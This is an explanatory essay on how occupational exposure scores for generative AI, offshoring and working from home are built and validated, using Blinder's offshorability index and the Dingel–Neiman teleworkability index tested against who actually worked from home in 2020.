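# Do AI job exposure measures work? Testing them against remote work in the pandemic

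## What occupational exposure measures claim and how they can be tested

An occupational exposure measure is a score for how much of an occupation's work a technology could do, speed up or relocate. Economists have built such scores for offshoring, automation and working from home, and the newest cover generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request. The OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use these scores to describe which workers AI may affect, as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) note in *Who Counts as Exposed?*.

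By itself, a high exposure score is only a judgement about the content of the work, though readers easily mistake it for a forecast of lost jobs. Separate evidence is needed to show whether that judgement helps predict what later happens to the workers.

### From job descriptions to a score

Most of the measures are built the same way. The researcher takes a list of small items describing each occupation, rates each item for the technology in question, and adds up the weighted ratings.

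The descriptions usually come from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. According to its online overview, the database has more than 900 occupation profiles and more than 19,000 task statements, which are grouped under broader work activities. A profile also covers the abilities an occupation requires, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness, and its working conditions, such as how often people work outdoors. The weights come from ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency. New releases come out every quarter, but each updates only part of the content, so a profile can be well out of date. Release 30.0, for example, updated the task ratings of 78 occupations, according to the database's update log, *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

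Researchers differ most in how they rate the items. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) review the methods in *AI and jobs*. Felten and colleagues rated abilities instead of tasks. AI specialists judged progress in applications such as image recognition, and crowd workers judged how each application related to each human ability. Webb looked for verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", that appear in both AI patents and task descriptions. More recently, several teams have used language models such as GPT-4 to do the rating.

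Mouchel and colleagues spell out the arithmetic. Their index covers 923 occupations and 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. For each pair, seven language models judge whether a current AI system could cut the time the task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. If it could not, the task scores 0. If a general-purpose AI system could do it alone, the task scores 1. If the saving would need further software, deeper integration with company systems or the ability to interpret images, the task scores 0.5. The score of occupation *k* is then

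$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

where β is the rating of task *i* and π is the share of the occupation's working time that the task takes up, with the shares adding to 1. Take an invented clerk who spends half the day drafting letters (rated 1), 30 percent of it updating records in a company system (0.5) and 20 percent receiving visitors (0). The clerk's score is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 0.65. That does not mean that 65 percent of the job will go, or even that AI would save 65 percent of the clerk's time.

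The weight of 0.5 in this scheme is a convention, and estimates of exposure depend heavily on it. Mouchel and colleagues recomputed an older, widely used set of GPT-4 ratings with different weights. If tasks that need extra software get no credit, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5. With half credit the number is 36.2 million, and with full credit it is 74.1 million, more than thirteen times the lowest count, even though the ratings of individual tasks stay the same. No data can settle which weight is right, because choosing one means deciding how much credit to give today for software that does not exist yet.

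Measures built this way are task-share measures, which score each occupation by the fraction of its work that qualifies. A whole-job measure instead gives each occupation a single yes or no. The best-known score for working from home is a whole-job measure, and an occupation gets a no if any one of a list of conditions holds, such as daily work outdoors.

Measures built this way share a weakness, whoever does the rating. The items describe work as people organise it now, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that influential technologies often change the process itself. A task can disappear because the new process doesn't need it, whether its rating was high or low.

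### Feasibility, adoption, changed work and lost jobs

People who call an occupation "exposed" may mean any of four things: that the technology could do its tasks (feasibility), that people in the occupation use the technology (adoption), that their work changes as a result, or that jobs or hiring are lost to the technology (displacement). An exposure score is evidence about feasibility, and each of the other claims needs its own evidence. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes what workers "could be doing" from what they are doing. The gaps between adoption, changes in the work and displacement get less attention. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find no commonly accepted interpretation of a high score. It might mean that the occupation will disappear, that its workers will need retraining, or only that they will do the same job somewhat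 differently.

The case of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, shows how much the claims can differ. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Hinton had a strong case on feasibility. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa 2025) describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, and later products that beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases.

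Adoption came more slowly. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. Some models lost accuracy on scans from hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data. Malpractice insurers were also reluctant to cover diagnoses that no physician had reviewed. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final read (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*), and a rating of tasks would not capture such a rule.

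Even a radiologist who uses an AI tool every day could work much as before. Most of the models Mousa describes detect a single finding in one type of image, and a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage software can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026).

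Work can also change greatly without jobs being lost. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans within a year. According to Mousa, no radiologist lost a job because of the change. Faster results led doctors to order more scans, and in the United States imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Radiologist employment has so far held up in the decade of AI too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10 percent over ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said that his 2016 remark was only about image analysis, which would make it a claim about feasibility rather than a forecast about jobs.

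Radiology is a favourable case for workers, and it would be a mistake to generalise from it. An ageing population raised demand for scans regardless of AI, and few other exposed occupations have payment rules that require a human signature. But the case does show that employment in an occupation can rise for a decade even when its feasibility score is correct.

### Ways of checking a score

If an exposure score is a measurement, it can be tested like one. The broadest test is construct validity, which *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) defines as how accurately an instrument reflects what it purports to measure. An "AI exposure" score would fail this test if it actually measured how much of a job is done at a desk. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) warns that such mismatches stay hidden as long as the assumptions behind a measure remain implicit or untested.

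AI exposure measures can give very different results. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) matched six of them to the same US survey data, 8.88 million yearly observations of workers from 2015 to 2024, and estimated how employment after 2022 varied with each. The estimates differed by a factor of eleven, and the estimate from Webb's patent-based measure had the opposite sign to those from the measures based on language models. Measures that disagree this much cannot all be good measures of the same thing. When Ogut and Yin applied a statistical screen, Webb's measure behaved as a separate construct and the other five were consistent with one another, though those five could still share an error.

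Discriminant validity is the narrower question of whether a measure behaves differently from measures of other things. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a tool for detecting depression, which should predict outcomes related to depression better than outcomes related to anxiety. If it predicts both equally well, a doctor cannot rely on it to choose the treatment. An AI exposure score has the same defect if it tracks the spread of video meetings as closely as the spread of AI.

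A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts the outcome that people use it to forecast. A work-from-home score has predictive validity if the occupations it rates as suited to remote work in March are the ones whose workers are at home in May. But good prediction does not prove that a score measures what its name says. Children's shoe sizes predict how well they read because both rise with age, but shoe size does not affect reading. Similarly, a score can forecast weak hiring correctly and still mislead policymakers about the cause, and therefore about the remedy.

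A placebo test can expose that error by checking the measure against an outcome that its supposed cause could not have produced. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so if a score for exposure to similar chatbots "predicts" changes in employment in 2020, something other than chatbots explains the link. Ogut and Yin ran such a test. Employment in more and less exposed occupations should have moved in parallel before 2022, but it diverged, mostly in 2020 and 2021. They therefore do not interpret their estimates as the effect of AI on jobs.

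The parallel movement matters because most studies of AI and employment use a design called difference-in-differences. It compares the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one:

effect = (after − before, more exposed) − (after − before, less exposed)

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, illustrate their version with financial analysts, whose work can easily be done from home, and construction carpenters, whose work cannot. Suppose that the junior share of new hires fell by 2 percentage points among carpenters and by 7 among analysts. The carpenters' decline represents whatever affected everyone, such as a slowing economy, and subtracting it from the analysts' decline leaves 5 points. These numbers are invented, but the difference is close to Lambert and Schindler's estimate for 2025. It means that, relative to carpenters, about one in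 20 new analyst hires was senior instead of junior.

The subtraction removes only the changes common to both groups. Anything else that affected analysts but not carpenters in the same years remains in the result and is attributed to the exposure being studied. The method cannot distinguish between two shocks that affect the same occupations at nearly the same time.

### The natural experiment of 2020

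The think tank Equitable Growth calls AI exposure scores conjecture. Its column *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* (2026) argues that nobody can know whether the scores are correct until there is evidence to compare them with. Such evidence exists for a closely related kind of score because of a natural experiment, which is an event outside researchers' control that abruptly changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. Researchers can use such an event much as they would use a trial of their own. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics described March 2020 as the start of "a new experiment in the American workplace".

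*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) uses O*NET surveys about ordinary working conditions to judge whether a job can be done from home, or its teleworkability. Its first version was dated 27 March 2020, early in the pandemic, and the surveys were about ordinary conditions, so knowledge of who actually went home could hardly have influenced the scores.

Employers also came under strong pressure to adopt remote work wherever they could, because the virus made commuting dangerous. In ordinary times, a feasible arrangement can go unused for years because managers distrust it or nobody has a reason to change. Dingel and Neiman note that in 2018 less than a quarter of full-time US workers did any work at home on an average day. During the pandemic, the gap between feasibility and adoption was probably as narrow as it will ever be for a technology with such broad reach.

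Surveys measured the shift to remote work early in the pandemic. *Work from Home After the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Bick, Blandin and Mertens, 2020) surveyed almost 5,000 working-age adults and found that the share of the workforce working entirely from home rose from 8.2 percent in February 2020 to 35.2 percent in May. *COVID-19 and Remote Work* (Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues, 2020) gathered 75,000 responses in April, May and July. Of the people employed before the pandemic, about half were working from home, including 33.0 percent who had recently switched from commuting. The surveys asked about different things, so their totals need not match. A total is also a weak test of an exposure measure, because a measure could match the national share while misidentifying which occupations can be done from home.

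The pandemic was an imperfect test of remote-work scores, because workers who lost their jobs cannot show whether those jobs would have moved home. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 10.1 percent of those employed before the pandemic reported being laid off or furloughed. Still, mass adoption followed the forecast from job descriptions within weeks, a test that AI scores have mostly lacked. If a remote-work score did badly under those conditions, it would be hard to trust a similar score for AI. A good result would be weaker evidence in favor of AI scores, because working from home moves existing tasks to another place, while AI performs some of them, improves from year to year, and spreads without an emergency that forces employers to adopt it. The 2020 score's performance is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what to expect from AI scores than as an estimate of their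 accuracy.

Remote work is also a rival explanation for what AI exposure scores appear to predict. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and working from home, while janitors and electricians rank near the bottom. Across occupations, Lambert and Schindler find a rank correlation of 0.77 between a common AI score and a common remote-work score, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A fall in hiring among "AI-exposed" occupations after 2022 is therefore also a fall among occupations that had gone remote during the pandemic.

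Remote work and AI adoption may even be causally linked. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) reports that occupations that took up remote work faster between 2019 and 2022 had larger increases in hiring for generative AI skills between 2022 and 2024, and argues that the shift to remote work led to these larger increases. If so, some of the effect that a regression attributes to remote work may have come through AI.

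## Blinder's offshorability index and what happened to the jobs it flagged

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former Clinton administration official, published a similar score for how easily jobs could be moved abroad thirteen years before the pandemic tested the work-from-home scores. In 2006 he had argued that office jobs would follow factory jobs overseas, and had guessed from industry totals that 42 to 56 million US jobs were vulnerable. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2007) replaced that guess with a count by occupation.

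### Three questions and a score

The index is based on a distinction between personal services, which need physical presence or face-to-face contact, and impersonal services, which a worker can deliver electronically with little loss of quality. The distinction has little to do with skill, since taxi drivers and surgeons both provide personal services, while data entry clerks and security analysts both provide impersonal ones.

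Blinder and a research assistant read the O*NET descriptions of 817 occupations and sorted them into four tiers by asking up to three questions about each. They first asked whether the worker must be close to a specific US location, as a farmer must. If not, they asked whether the worker must be close to the rest of the work unit, as a factory worker must but an editor generally need not. If so, they asked whether the whole unit must be in the United States.

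| Tier | Answers | Score | Occupations | Workers, 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, highly offshorable | No US location needed, no need to be near the work unit | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 million | Programmers, data entry keyers |
| II, offshorable | Must be near the unit, but the unit can be abroad | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 million | Most factory jobs, credit analysts |
| III, non-offshorable | Must be near the unit, and the unit must be in the US | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 million | Shipping clerks, radio announcers |
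| IV, highly non-offshorable | Must be near a specific US location | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 million | Nurses, taxi drivers, professors |

Within a tier, the exact score was a matter of judgement. Financial analysts got 76 because their most important activities, such as analysing data and using computers, need no physical presence. Sales managers got 26, largely because O*NET rates influencing others and dealing with the public as important to their work. Yet O*NET gives both occupations the same rating, 84 out of 100, for maintaining personal relationships. The scores only rank occupations, so data entry at 100 is easier to move offshore than medical transcription at 95, but the five-point gap doesn't measure how much easier.

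To turn the ranking into a number of offshorable jobs, Blinder tried three cutoffs. The top two tiers alone included 22.2 percent of 2004 jobs, or 28.9 million. Lowering the cutoff to a score of 37 raised the share to 25.6 percent, and including the whole third tier raised it to 29.0 percent, or 37.8 million jobs. Blinder's best guess was 26 to 29 percent.

Later discussion often dropped the conditions the paper attached to this estimate. The estimate covered jobs that would become *potentially* offshorable within "a decade or two", assuming normal technical progress. In the terms used for AI scores, it was a claim about feasibility. Blinder expected only a fraction of these jobs to move and did not estimate how many.

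### How far other raters agreed

Because the scores were subjective, Blinder hired a human resources professional to rate the occupations independently. The two raters agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all for 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 percent. Blinder reports a kappa of 0.79 for this comparison, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That looks like a mistake, since the paper's formula and counts give 0.44. Among the 202 occupations that both raters considered offshorable to some degree, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.38.

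Blinder also tried a formula with no human judgement about individual occupations. It took five O*NET attributes that suggest face-to-face work, such as caring for others and selling, and combined the importance *I* and required level *L* of each into a score for occupation *j*:

$$S_j = \sum_{i=1}^{5} I_{ij}^{2/3} L_{ij}^{1/3}$$

A low total should mean a job is easy to move. Across 259 occupations, the formula's ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with Blinder's. Telemarketers ranked 8th on Blinder's list and 208th on the formula's, probably because the formula treats selling as something people do in person. Blinder took such cases as evidence against mechanical scoring, and this example supports his view.

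In *A replication study of Alan Blinder's "How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?"*, Smith had a larger group of raters, Harvard MBA students, repeat the exercise. Their ratings came closer to Blinder's, with a correlation of 0.60, and their estimates of the offshorable share ranged from 21 to 42 percent.

All these raters were judging whole occupations, although one secretary's job may be easy to move and another's impossible. In *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, Blinder and Krueger (2009) therefore surveyed individual workers, telephoning 2,513 people in the labour force in the summer of 2008. The share of jobs classed as offshorable was 25.3 percent when workers said whether their job could be done remotely, 27.5 percent when the measure used their answers to more detailed questions about face-to-face contact and how far quality would suffer at a distance, and about 23 percent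 when professional coders judged each worker's description of the job.

The totals are close to one another and to the 2007 estimate, but the measures often disagree about which jobs qualify. Any two of the three agreed on 70 to 79 percent of jobs, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.47. Much of that agreement is on jobs that obviously cannot be moved offshore. The workers' own answers and the coders' ratings both classed the same 8.1 percent of jobs as offshorable, but they disagreed about a further 29.8 percent. If the two had been unrelated, they would still have overlapped on about 5 percent. The estimate that about a quarter of jobs were offshorable was therefore much firmer than any list of those jobs.

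### The next ten years

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to Census Bureau data on 414 occupations and found that the higher-scoring ones had not grown more slowly over the following decade. The result held with and without weighting occupations by size, and with and without the bottom tier.

Of the 26 highly offshorable occupations for which Ozimek had data, 15 gained jobs and 11 lost them, according to Ben Casselman's New York Times report on the study, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*. Together, the 26 occupations lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years, while the second tier gained more than 1.5 million. In the top tier, data entry shrank and the number of actuaries grew.

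Employment totals are an indirect test of offshoring. Employers can move some of an occupation's jobs abroad while its domestic employment still grows, if demand rises fast enough. Domestic employment can also fall without offshoring because software does the work. A commentary published by the Cato Institute reported that the United States lost 68,000 computer programming jobs, nearly 15 percent, between 2002 and 2005, but gained 210,570 jobs in four other computer occupations on the offshorable list. Ozimek's test needs some idea of how the occupations would have grown without offshoring.

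Blinder's paper provides a rough baseline for how these occupations would have grown without offshoring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected each occupation's growth from 2004 to 2014, and the projections had almost no correlation with the offshorability scores. Blinder suspected that the bureau was too optimistic about the offshorable jobs, but Ozimek's evidence suggests it wasn't. The comparison is imperfect because the bureau had tried to account for offshoring, but it makes a large hidden loss of jobs to offshoring less likely.

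Offshoring could also have hurt workers whose jobs stayed in the country. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that used Blinder's index, argued that the mere availability of foreign workers puts downward pressure on wages. Blinder had found some support for this in 2004 data, where the 5.7 million workers in the most offshorable occupations earned about 14 percent less than their education would predict. But when Blinder and Krueger used data on individual workers, they found that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or the chance of being laid off.

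The scores did predict growth in working from home. The share of employed Americans working at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and Ozimek found that over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations with the highest offshorability scores. The relationship was highly statistically significant in every model. Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that has an interest in good news about remote work. Parts of the report rely on Upwork's data, but the tests of job growth and home working use public data that others can check.

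### Work that could go anywhere

Blinder put a job in the top tier if the worker need not be near a particular US location or near colleagues. The tier is therefore linked to home working, because such a worker could be in Bangalore or at home in Ohio. None of the three questions is about which of these an employer would choose.

A team assembler, in the second tier, scores 65 because a company can move the whole factory, but no assembler can do the job from home. The index therefore combines two kinds of mobility, and only the office jobs among its high scorers could have produced the rise in remote work. It may still be a sound measure of whether work could move abroad, and fails only when people use it to predict that the work will move.

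Blinder later explained the error in the New York Times in September 2019, as quoted by Governing. He had thought the huge gap in labour costs would push the work "to India rather than to South Dakota". He added that moving work has other costs, which people were not considering much at the time. Blinder and Krueger had already used the South Dakota option in 2009 to distinguish outsourcing from offshoring, writing that Citigroup outsources jobs but does not offshore them when it hires another US company to run a call centre there.

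Some of the neglected costs are fixed costs of organisation. In the model in *Services Across Borders* (Patnaik, 2026), a company that sets up its own offshore centre gets the cheapest labour but pays the most up front, so only the most productive companies do it. As they expand, they bid up offshore wages, which makes the move less attractive for the next company. If the model is right, a large wage gap can persist for years without most employers acting on it.

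### Wrong or early?

Ozimek's data end before the pandemic, when millions of employers learned to manage staff remotely. In *Telemigration and development*, Baldwin and Dingel (2021) asked how many of the newly remote jobs would now go abroad. They explain that the teleworkability index, which Dingel co-developed, cannot answer this because it only measures whether the same worker can do the job from home. Offshoring also requires finding a different worker in another country who can do it well enough. That is harder for remote-capable jobs because they tend to demand more command of English, persuasion and social perceptiveness than other jobs.

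Their estimate starts from trade instead of job descriptions. If an American company pays someone in India to do office work, the payment is an import of services, so a rough count of these "telemigrants" is

telemigrants = value of service imports ÷ average annual wage abroad

In 2019 the United States imported about $11 billion of "other business services" from India, enough to pay for 2.38 million workers at Indian wages of roughly $4,500 a year. Baldwin and Dingel then estimated the effect of better technology using a gravity model, in which trade grows with the size of two economies and falls with the distance between them. They treated better technology as a 25 percent cut in distance, which would bring Bangalore about as close to a Californian company as Taipei is. In the model, imports would rise by about 18 percent, adding 420,000 telemigrants (people working remotely for employers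 in another country) in India and fewer than 70,000 each in China, Brazil and Canada. By comparison, Blinder counted about 29 to 38 million jobs as offshorable.

The arithmetic is crude, as Baldwin and Dingel acknowledge, since it treats every dollar of imports as wages. A bigger worry is that the model partly assumes its conclusion. It assumes that trade responds to costs at a constant rate, so a small fall in costs can never have a large effect. Baldwin and Dingel therefore built a second model in which it can. In that model, rich countries are far more productive in a few sophisticated services and have a modest lead, of about the same size, in each of the others. High trade costs keep foreign suppliers out of these ordinary services. Once those costs fall past a certain point, a wide range of services becomes cheaper abroad at almost the same time. Nobody has established which model fits,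 and before costs reach that point both would predict what Ozimek saw.

More recent data show remote-friendly work growing faster abroad than in the US. Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025), written with economists at the Upjohn Institute and the University of Minnesota, uses online professional profiles to track the workforces of US-based companies with more than 50 employees. It splits roles at the median by how often their job advertisements offer remote work. From 2019 to 2024, headcount in the more remote-friendly roles grew by 48.7 percent abroad and 34.2 percent in the US. In the other roles, it grew by 28.6 percent abroad and 28.9 percent in the US. The gap between foreign and domestic growth was 13.1 percentage points wider where foreign pay was 10 percent lower relative to US pay for the same role.

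Blinder's argument implies this pattern, and the less remote-friendly roles, which show no gap, serve as a comparison group. But a difference in growth rates does not show that jobs left the country. Remote-friendly roles also grew faster than other roles inside the United States, and Revelio Labs notes that some of the foreign hiring serves foreign customers. The pandemic did not start the trend, since the foreign share of these companies' workers was already rising in 2017, and the rise slowed after mid-2022.

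Other evidence on multinationals is less alarming for workers at home. Marette, Umana-Dajud and Vicard (2025), in *Multinationals Here and There*, compared companies across several countries and found that after the pandemic multinationals increased employment more in their domestic affiliates than in their foreign ones, and this lasted through 2022. They did not examine remote-friendly roles separately, so both findings can be true. Hiring abroad can also support jobs at home. *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms* estimates that when a US multinational's foreign employment rises by 10 percent, employment at the US parent rises by 1.3 percent. But offshoring by companies that split their production chain across countries reduces employment at purely domestic competitors.

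Forecasts of offshoring have revived along with the trend itself. Fortune (2023) reported an estimate by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom that about 15 percent of US service support jobs, such as software development and customer service, could move overseas within the decade. Such forecasts are now difficult to check because AI can do some of the same work. The evidence is already mixed for call centres, a standard example of offshorable work. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in 2026 that overseas call centre employment was still growing fast, while Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts the worldwide total 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found no significant difference between the effects of AI coding assistants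 on programmer hiring in companies' home countries and in India, though its estimates are imprecise.

The "decade or two" from 2007 ends in 2027. Many people read the index as a forecast of mass job losses. That forecast was wrong, and calling it "early" is too generous while American employment in remote-friendly roles is still growing faster than in other roles. The weaker prediction, that companies would come to do more of this work abroad, is better described as early. Blinder's actual claim was that the work could be done from far away, which has held up well for office jobs. But employment figures could hardly have refuted that claim, because a high score is consistent with an employer either moving a job to India or keeping it in South Dakota.

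## The teleworkability index and who worked from home in 2020

A high score on Blinder's index could mean that a job might move abroad or to the worker's own home in the US. In March 2020, Dingel and Neiman used the same general approach to measure only whether jobs can be done from home. They sorted nearly 1,000 occupations by whether people can do them entirely from home. By their count, the occupations that qualify make up 37 percent of US jobs and earn 46 percent of US wages.

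### Fifteen ways to get a no

The index uses two O*NET questionnaires, one about the physical and social conditions of a job and one about the activities it involves. In the median occupation, about 25 people answered each question. Dingel and Neiman picked fifteen criteria, and an occupation that meets any of them counts as impossible to do from home.

Seven of the conditions concern the setting. An occupation gets a no if its average worker uses email less than once a month, or if at least once a week that worker deals with violent people, faces disease or infection, or risks minor burns, cuts, bites or stings. It also gets a no if the average worker spends most of the time walking or running, or most of the time in protective equipment, or if a majority of workers are outdoors every day. The other eight conditions concern activities. An occupation gets a no if workers rate any of these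 as very important to the job: general physical activity, moving objects, controlling machines, operating vehicles, repairing mechanical equipment, repairing electronic equipment, inspecting equipment or structures, and working directly with the public.

Travel agents show how the rules work. They use email all the time, work indoors, don't wear hard hats and seldom face violence or infection at work, so none of the first seven conditions should rule them out. They don't lift, drive, repair or inspect anything either. But they do work directly with the public, which is presumably why the index classifies them as unable to work from home, since any one of the fifteen conditions is enough to rule an occupation out. Yet when Dingel and Neiman scored the occupations by hand as a check, both judged that travel agents could work from home.

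In symbols, let *F* be 1 if occupation *k* meets condition *c* and 0 if it doesn't. The occupation's score is

$$T_k = \prod_{c=1}^{15} (1 - F_{k,c})$$

which is 1 only if every *F* is 0. The headline figures weight these scores by the number of workers *N* and the average wage *w* in each occupation, using official figures for 2018:

$$\text{share of jobs} = \frac{\sum_k N_k T_k}{\sum_k N_k} \qquad \text{share of wages} = \frac{\sum_k N_k w_k T_k}{\sum_k N_k w_k}$$

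The teleworkability index classifies 37 percent of jobs as possible to do entirely at home. These jobs account for 46 percent of wages, assuming people in all occupations work the same hours. This implies that the average job that can be done at home pays about 45 percent more than the average job that can't.

Some of the fifteen conditions affect the result far more than others. Wearing protective equipment rules out occupations with 39 percent of all jobs, but other conditions would rule out most of those jobs anyway. Occupations with 14 percent of jobs fail only one condition, usually the one about working with the public. Dropping that condition would raise the share of jobs classed as teleworkable from 37 to about 46 percent.

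The hand-scored check also found errors in the other direction, with the rules wrongly classifying childcare workers, couriers, and ushers and ticket takers as able to work from home. These workers have to be where the child, the parcel or the audience is, even though their work is not especially dirty, dangerous or strenuous. Blinder's first question, whether the worker must be near a particular place, would have excluded all of them, but none of the fifteen conditions covers this.

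The headline figure of 37 percent also depends on the employment data used with the list. Dingel and Neiman's own estimate for the United States is 41 percent when they use International Labour Organization data to compare countries. Langemeier and Tito (2021), in *The Ability to Work Remotely*, applied the same definitions to the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and got about 42 percent for February 2020. A later survey total within a few points of 37 percent is therefore only weak evidence that the index is accurate.

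Applying American job descriptions to other countries is even riskier. Dingel and Neiman estimated that people could do 14 percent of jobs in Ghana and 21 percent in Laos from home. A separate study, based on workers' descriptions of their own tasks, estimated roughly 5 percent for Ghana and 9 percent for Laos.

### Variants of the index

Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the rules once they had data on who had worked from home. The table shows the main changes, based on *Teleworking and lost work during the pandemic* (Dey, Frazis and colleagues, 2021). The numbers are cut-offs on O*NET's five-point scales.

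| Job characteristic | Dingel and Neiman | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Working directly with the public | No if above 4 | Not used |
| Exposure to disease | No if above 4 | Not used |
| Wearing protective equipment | No if above 3.5 | Not used |
| Walking and running | No if above 3.5 | No if above 4 |
| Working outdoors | No if above 4.5 | No if above 4 |
| Standing, kneeling, bending, working with the hands | Not used | No if any is above 4 |
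| Noise, extreme temperatures, contaminants | Not used | No if any is above 4 |
| Email | Must be above 3 | Not used |
| Computer use, sitting, climate-controlled indoor setting | Not used | All must be above 3 |

In the household survey for May and June 2020, the new rules raise the number of workers in suitable occupations from 61.2 million to 65.4 million. This increase is the net result of larger movements in both directions. Dropping the rule about the public adds people who serve customers by phone or screen, but the new rules exclude most schoolteachers. The original rules put 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers in suitable occupations, and teachers account for about six percentage points of the 37 percent.

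*Who and how many can work from home?* replaced the questionnaires with ratings from online crowd workers, who read descriptions of each occupation's tasks and judged whether someone could do them at home. By these ratings, 38 percent of jobs in Norway could be done at home, with a lower bound of 24 percent and an upper bound of 51 percent. The central figure is close to Dingel and Neiman's, but the range is so wide that most plausible estimates would fall within it.

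Another American index, by Montenovo and co-authors, is based on what remote work needs rather than what prevents it. An occupation counts as teleworkable if its workers make heavy use of email, phone and memos. Langemeier and Tito calculated both this index and Dingel and Neiman's from O*NET releases going back to 2003. By February 2020 the teleworkable share of employment was similar on the two indexes, at about 42 percent on Dingel and Neiman's and almost 50 percent on Montenovo's. But the share had hardly changed in seventeen years on Dingel and Neiman's index, while it had risen by more than 40 percentage points on Montenovo's.

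The line stayed flat even though home broadband and video calls spread widely between 2003 and 2020 and made much more office work possible at home. The fifteen conditions are mainly physical obstacles, so the index cannot capture that change, because an accountant's job in 2003 involved no more lifting or protective equipment than it does now. Langemeier and Tito call the index a measure of "no physical presence", which is a more accurate name than teleworkability. It worked as a measure of teleworkability in 2020 because the technology was already in place.

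### Who went home

The index did well on its first test, which used data from before the pandemic. In June 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Ability to work from home*, which matched Dingel and Neiman's method to a 2017–18 survey of 10,071 employees. Only about 4 percent of employees in occupations classified as impossible to do from home had paid days of working entirely at home, compared with about 25 percent in the other occupations. The article treated the 4 percent as strong support for the index. That is a little generous, because only about 13 percent of the whole sample teleworked, so if occupations had been classified at random, about 13 percent of employees in the "impossible" group would have teleworked.

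The pandemic gave a harder test. From May 2020 the Current Population Survey asked people whether they had teleworked at any time in the last four weeks because of the coronavirus. Dey and colleagues split the answers by occupation:

| Percentage who teleworked because of the pandemic | May–June 2020 | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 33.3 | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| Yes under the original rules | 57.2 | 44.3 | 41.2 |
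| No under the original rules | 14.0 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| Yes under the revised rules | 54.9 | 44.1 | 40.6 |
| No under the revised rules | 13.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

Workers in occupations classified as teleworkable were about four times as likely to telework as other workers, and the ratio grew slightly over the year. That is a good result for a classification based on questions about such things as burns and email. But in May and June, about 26 million people in teleworkable occupations did not report teleworking, and nearly 11 million in other occupations did. The classification matched what workers did in 73 percent of cases, a kappa of 0.44. Coincidentally, Blinder and the second rater agreed at about the same level on which jobs were offshorable.

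The revised rules reduced the second kind of error by about a fifth in the later months but did not change the first much. Dey and colleagues wrote these rules after seeing the telework data, so the better fit is not an independent test of them.

A second survey came closer to measuring what the index is meant to capture. Bick, Blandin and Mertens (2020), in *Work from Home Before and After the COVID-19 Outbreak*, asked people how many days they had worked and how many days they had commuted in the previous week, and counted workers as fully home-based only if they had not commuted at all. In this revised version of their paper, the fully home-based share of workers rose from 7.6 percent in February to 31.4 percent in May, a little below the 35 percent in their first version. Almost all of the rise came from people who stayed in the same job and stopped commuting. This helps the test because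 it means that existing jobs moved home, rather than workers simply switching to jobs that were already home-based.

The 31.4 percent is close to the predicted 37 percent, but the errors in the household survey ran in both directions, so they partly cancel out in the total.

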